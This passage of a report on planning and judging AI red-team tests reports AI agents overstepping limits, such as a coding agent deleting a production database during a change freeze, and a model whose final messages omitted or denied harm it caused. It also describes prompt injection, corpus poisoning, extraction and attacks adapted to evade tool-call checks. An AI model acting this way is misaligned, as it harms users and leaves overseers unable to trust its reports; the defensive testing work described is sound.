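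IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Only 40 per cent of organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data at all, which makes the 92 per cent less striking. IBM also puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. These averages don't show how often either attack occurs. Neither IBM publication gives a figure for corpus poisoning.

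MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is a poor guide to how often attacks occur. EC-Council, a training body, counts 57 case studies in it, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a recent project added more than 20. The case studies include both real attacks and researchers' exercises, and Cunningham and Dotter don't say how many there are of each. The catalogue's new filter is more useful for planning because it separates mature techniques from emerging ones.

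The AI Incident Database's scope is a problem because it covers every kind of harm that involves AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident, so counting reports would give famous cases too much weight. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, and a company that quietly fixes a leak has no reason to submit one.

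Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, looked only at incidents in which an AI agent took the harmful action. They gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, checked them against the most detailed sources they could open, and had to correct 76 of the records. They kept 199:

| Kind of incident | Number | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
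| Harm in real use | 72 | 2 |
| Attack that researchers demonstrated on a shipped product | 89 | 76 |
| Developer's own evaluation | 28 | Not given |
| Attack campaign described in a threat report | 10 | Not given |

No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 cases of real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. The agents in these cases most often acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or used authority that nobody had limited (21).

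The count includes only incidents in which the agent chose the harmful action, which would exclude both the Drift theft and the McKinsey vulnerability, so it doesn't show that prompt injection is rarer than credential theft. The count does suggest a test that planners focused on attacks tend to omit. A tester could ask the example assistant to close "my old tickets" and check whether it also closes a colleague's.

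### Rare attacks or rare discoveries?

An attack method may have few reports because few attackers use it or because few victims recognise it. A company whose credentials are stolen may eventually see strange logins, but an employee who gets a wrong helpdesk number from an assistant may assume it was a hallucination.

Even a company that suspects poisoning may struggle to confirm it. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) examines a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source research assistant, gave one user a false result. The log was enough to trace the problem to the knowledge base, but it didn't record which function call had read the poisoned file. After the analyst ruled out irrelevant code, 1,518 candidate calls remained, and checking them by hand would take hours. The researchers' tool found the right call in all eight incidents they tried.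 But it covers only applications whose steps run in an order fixed by the code, and such an investigation would start only after a user complained.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers carry out 300 credential thefts and 300 corpus poisonings. Companies notice 60 per cent of the thefts and 2 per cent of the poisonings, and publish half of what they notice. The public record would then contain 90 thefts and 3 poisonings, although the two attacks were equally common.

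Incident counts are therefore a good reason to spend time testing for common attacks, but a weak reason to skip attacks that are rarely reported. For poisoning and extraction, the company has to rely more on facts about its own system. In the example assistant, the fact that 2,000 people can write to the wiki matters more than the lack of published cases.

### Covering the components or following the attacker

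LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* distinguishes two ways to organise testing. LevelBlue is a security company that sells both kinds of test.

In an architecture-led test, testers go through the system's components and trust boundaries, ask how each could fail, and try the most relevant attacks on each. Engineers receive a list of faults matched to the parts they maintain. In a threat-led test, testers adopt an adversary's goal and chain several steps to try to reach it. The company learns how far they got, which controls failed and what the defenders noticed.

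LevelBlue recommends architecture-led testing for a product that is new or still in development, and threat-led testing for a product already connected to sensitive systems. It also warns that testing without a clear method can become a run through known categories or a stunt, such as a clever jailbreak that doesn't demonstrate a real risk.

Suppose the company with the example assistant can pay for 20 tester-days, which two people could fit into the agreed 15 working days. The figures below are one reasonable way to divide them:

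| Work | Architecture-led | Threat-led | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design walkthrough | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Web application and its endpoints | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Search and permission checks (data extraction) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Wiki, ingestion and vector database (poisoned document) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Service accounts, build system and cloud (stolen engineer account) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Ticketing tool | 2 | 0 | 2 |
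| Unnoticed copying, mostly by a script | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logs, alerts and response | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Report | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The architecture-led plan would probably find an endpoint that needs no login. But three days on the service accounts may produce a list of excessive permissions without showing that one of them leads to the salary folder. One day on logs is enough to check that records exist, but not to see whether an analyst reacts. The plan also omits the departing employee's script, because copying documents the employee is allowed to read isn't a fault in any component.

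The threat-led plan leaves the web application and the ticketing tool untested unless one of the four attackers happens to go through them. It could miss a flaw like the one CodeWall reported at McKinsey, or an instruction that an outsider hides in a support ticket. An early success can also leave faults undiscovered. If the team reaches the salary canary through the ingestion account on the second day, it has little reason to look for another route, and the company may fix that route while another stays open.

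The mixed plan suits this assistant better. The causes IBM cites are a reason to put three days back into exposed interfaces, and so is the fact that the ticketing tool reads text from outsiders. This leaves less time for depth elsewhere. With four days for the stolen account instead of six, the company would have to hand over the ingestion credential sooner if the team got stuck. Two days for poisoning might cover one subject, such as helpdesk numbers, instead of several.

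LevelBlue advises companies to do the architecture-led work first, so that the attackers don't waste time on basic faults. In a single short engagement, though, any unannounced attacks have to come first.

### What a run of failures proves

The same attack on a language model can fail once and succeed the next time, so testers repeat it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. Then:

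chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)^n

If the team sees no success, it can work out the largest p that remains plausible. By convention, this is the value that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time, called the 95 per cent upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
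| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After 100 failed attempts, the success rate is probably below about 3 per cent, but the attack may still work. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method, the Wilson interval, which gives an upper limit of about 20 per cent after 15 clean sessions and 11 per cent after 30.

A success rate below 3 per cent may sound safe, but an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. The red team therefore has a 37 per cent chance of missing it altogether. The departing employee's script asks 4,000 questions. If each of them were an attempt, the two would compare like this:

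| True success rate | Red team sees a success in 100 attempts | Attacker gets a success in 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 33% |

If an attack succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, the red team would most likely report a clean result and the attacker would almost certainly succeed. The company can narrow that gap by running more automated attempts or by limiting how many an attacker gets. If the assistant locked an account after 50 suspicious questions, an attacker with one account would have only about a 5 per cent chance of success. An attacker with 20 accounts would still have a 63 per cent chance.

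### Why the real bound is usually weaker

The formula treats every attempt as new evidence, but attempts often repeat one another. In the poisoning test, the team asks 20 wordings five times each. If a wording that fails once tends to fail again, the 100 attempts contain less information than 100 different ones would. A rough correction is:

effective attempts = attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of repeats per wording, and r is the correlation between those repeats, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If m is 5 and r is 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3 to 9 per cent. If r is 1, they are equivalent to 20, and the bound is 14 per cent.

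Counting questions can be even more misleading in permission tests. In the extraction test, the team uses the marketing employee's account to ask about eight canaries in 15 wordings each. If none of the 120 questions leaks anything, the formula gives a bound of 2.5 per cent. But a working permission check depends only on the document and the user, so the team has really tested eight documents, and the bound on the share of documents that leak is 31 per cent. Even that bound assumes the canaries resemble the rest of the folder. The team created them last week with a correct list of permitted readers, whereas the document most likely to leak is an old one whose list nobody has updated. The company would learn more from a script that compares every document's stored list with its current permissions than from another thousand questions.

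Real attackers also learn from their failures. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as offline tests and ran them on five current models, with defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. Where the defence was a check on tool calls, such as a list of permitted actions or a spending cap, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (about 4 per cent). The researchers then adapted some of the attacks to the check. For example, one check relied on a website's list of pages that automated visitors should avoid, so they moved the data to a page that wasn't on the list. Harm occurred in 98 of the 352 adapted sessions (28 per cent). The difference is large, although the two rates don't cover the same cases because the researchers adapted fewer than half of the defended tests.

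Tracking where data came from worked better than checking the form of an action. It allowed harm in none of the 141 ordinary sessions and three of the 62 adapted ones. A red team that runs a fixed list of 100 prompts can bound the attack success rate only for that list. The team should report how long a person spent changing the attack after each failed attempt, because no formula accounts for an attacker who finds a better method.

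### Could the test have succeeded?

A clean result can also come from a test that never reached the weakness. Of the 108 tests that Wang and colleagues built, 51 at first produced no harm in any of the five models. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these without any change to the test, so newer models may have stopped making those mistakes. Another 16, nearly a third of the 51, produced harm in at least one model only after the researchers revised the test, for example by giving the agent more steps or restoring a detail of the product, so those clean results were at least partly due to the test. Several data thefts depended on the product displaying images in its replies, which sends a request to the attacker's server, and the first versions of the tests had left out the image display.

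The researchers told an inexpensive model to follow every instruction it read, then ran it through each test. It caused no harm in 44 of the 51 tests with clean results, compared with only six of the 55 that had produced harm. If even this model causes no harm, the test may not contain an opportunity to cause it.

In the extraction test, the finance manager's account already provides a similar check. For other attacks, the red team can switch off the defence on the copy of the assistant and see whether the attack works. The report should give this check, the number of attempts and the model version beside each clean result.

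### When a result expires

A result describes the system on the day of the test. Wang and colleagues found that differences in the environment and the task explained 75 per cent of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained 2 per cent. The models were all recent, so a switch from a much older one could matter more. Still, a company that retests only when it changes models would miss most of what affects the outcome.

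| What changes | Results that expire | Results that mostly survive |
|---|---|---|
| The model or the system prompt | Whether the assistant believes a poisoned page or follows a planted instruction | Permission checks made before the model receives any text |
| The corpus, chunking or embedding model | Which poisoned pages the search retrieves, and how much of a folder questions can extract | What a stolen service account can do |
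| Permissions, roles or service accounts | What each account can read, and every path from the engineer's login | How the model responds to text it has already received |
| Log formats or alert rules | Whether anyone notices | Whether the attack works |

The supplier of a rented model may change it when the company has released nothing new, so the application should record the model version with each answer. The example assistant's corpus also changes every night. No test result covers exactly the system that staff will use the next day, so the company needs some automated tests.

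A finding can become an automatic regression test, which developers run after every change to see whether an old fault has returned, if its input is fixed and code can decide the outcome. Good candidates from the earlier tests include:

- The marketing account asks about a salary canary, and the test fails if the canary is among the passages sent to the model.
- A script calls each endpoint without logging in, and the test fails if any private one answers.
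- A revoked token tries to read a document.
- An outside ticket asks for a canary, and the test fails if the update contains it.

The code should examine logs and stored data and ignore the assistant's account of its own actions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied that harm in 77 of them.

A permission test needs only one run per release. A test that depends on the model's choice needs more, because five runs would catch an attack with a 10 per cent success rate only 41 per cent of the time, while thirty would catch it 96 per cent of the time. Cost is a weak reason to do fewer runs, since Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning their whole set on one new model at between $0.54 and $47.

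Some findings can't become regression tests. Code can check that an alert fires at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, but not that the person on call will understand it. Regression tests also detect only known faults, so a growing set of passes can make a team too confident that there are no new faults.

### What automated red teaming finds and misses

Automated tools go further than regression tests by choosing and adapting attacks themselves. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that takes a goal in plain language, picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of disguising a prompt, and scores the responses. They report a success rate of about 85 per cent against Meta's Llama Scout model with no human-written code, and claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours.

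All three work for Dreadnode, which develops the tool. The case study attacks a single model, with goals such as getting it to write a guide to deploying ransomware. A high score there shows that the tool is good at jailbreaks, but not whether it would notice that Ana can still read the payroll folder, because a bare model isn't connected to any folders.

Automation can also test more than prompts. If CodeWall's account is correct, its agent found the open endpoint and the SQL injection at McKinsey by itself. Software probably works best where success leaves a sign it can recognise, such as a database error or a canary in an answer. It does worse where the tester has to know the business. A false phone number looks much like a real one, and an agent can't tell that a folder concerns an unannounced merger unless a person explains it.

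Wang and colleagues used AI agents to build and review their tests, and their results give some idea of how reliable such judgements are. In one trial, the automated reviews and checks rejected all eight builds that had a serious fault, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only six of the rebuilds matched the originals on whether the incident happened again. Both samples are small, but they support using automation to produce many candidate tests and having a person check any result the company intends to rely on.

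### Is it security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues make the best-known criticism of the field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They surveyed recent exercises and the research literature and found that practice varied in almost every respect, including the purpose of the exercise, what the testers attacked, who they were, and what the organisation did with the results. The purpose was often vague. They accept that red teaming can be valuable and that companies may use it well in private, but they argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

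The charge fits some assessments. If the company has already fixed the release date, hasn't decided who will fix which problems, and publishes only that a red team took part, no result could have changed anything.

Feffer later joined Sinha and colleagues in proposing a remedy, which is for AI red teams to adopt the formal rules of engagement and realistic adversaries of older security testing. They also answer the complaint that red teams keep finding flaws that nobody can fix. Ordinary security has such flaws too, including Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses. The industry patches specific exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and adds other layers of defence. For AI, they advise treating an unfixable weakness as a class and recording each way to exploit it as a separate vulnerability. The example company can't eliminate prompt injection, but it can block ticket updates from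 carrying a canary to an outsider, and test that the block keeps working.

That answers the complaint about method well, but it doesn't show that the testing works. An assessment protects a company only if someone repairs what it finds, and organisations often leave known flaws in ordinary software unfixed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. The record for AI findings may be better or worse, since a wrong permission takes minutes to correct but a model's weakness may have no fix.

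Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether AI red teaming reduces incidents. The case for it rests on individual flaws that testers found and developers repaired, and on the plausible idea that this left attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. Simply comparing companies that commission red teams with those that don't would be misleading, because the first group probably spends more on security overall and may also detect more incidents.

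A fair trial would randomly assign products to an assessment now or a year later. If 5 per cent of products had a serious incident each year and red teaming halved that rate, the trial would need about 900 products in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations have that many AI products, and unnoticed incidents would make the difference even harder to detect.

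A single company can at least measure whether an assessment led to fixes. It can assign each finding an owner and a deadline, have the red team repeat every successful attack after the deadline, and count how many still work. If eight of ten do, the assessment has changed very little, even if the report was good.
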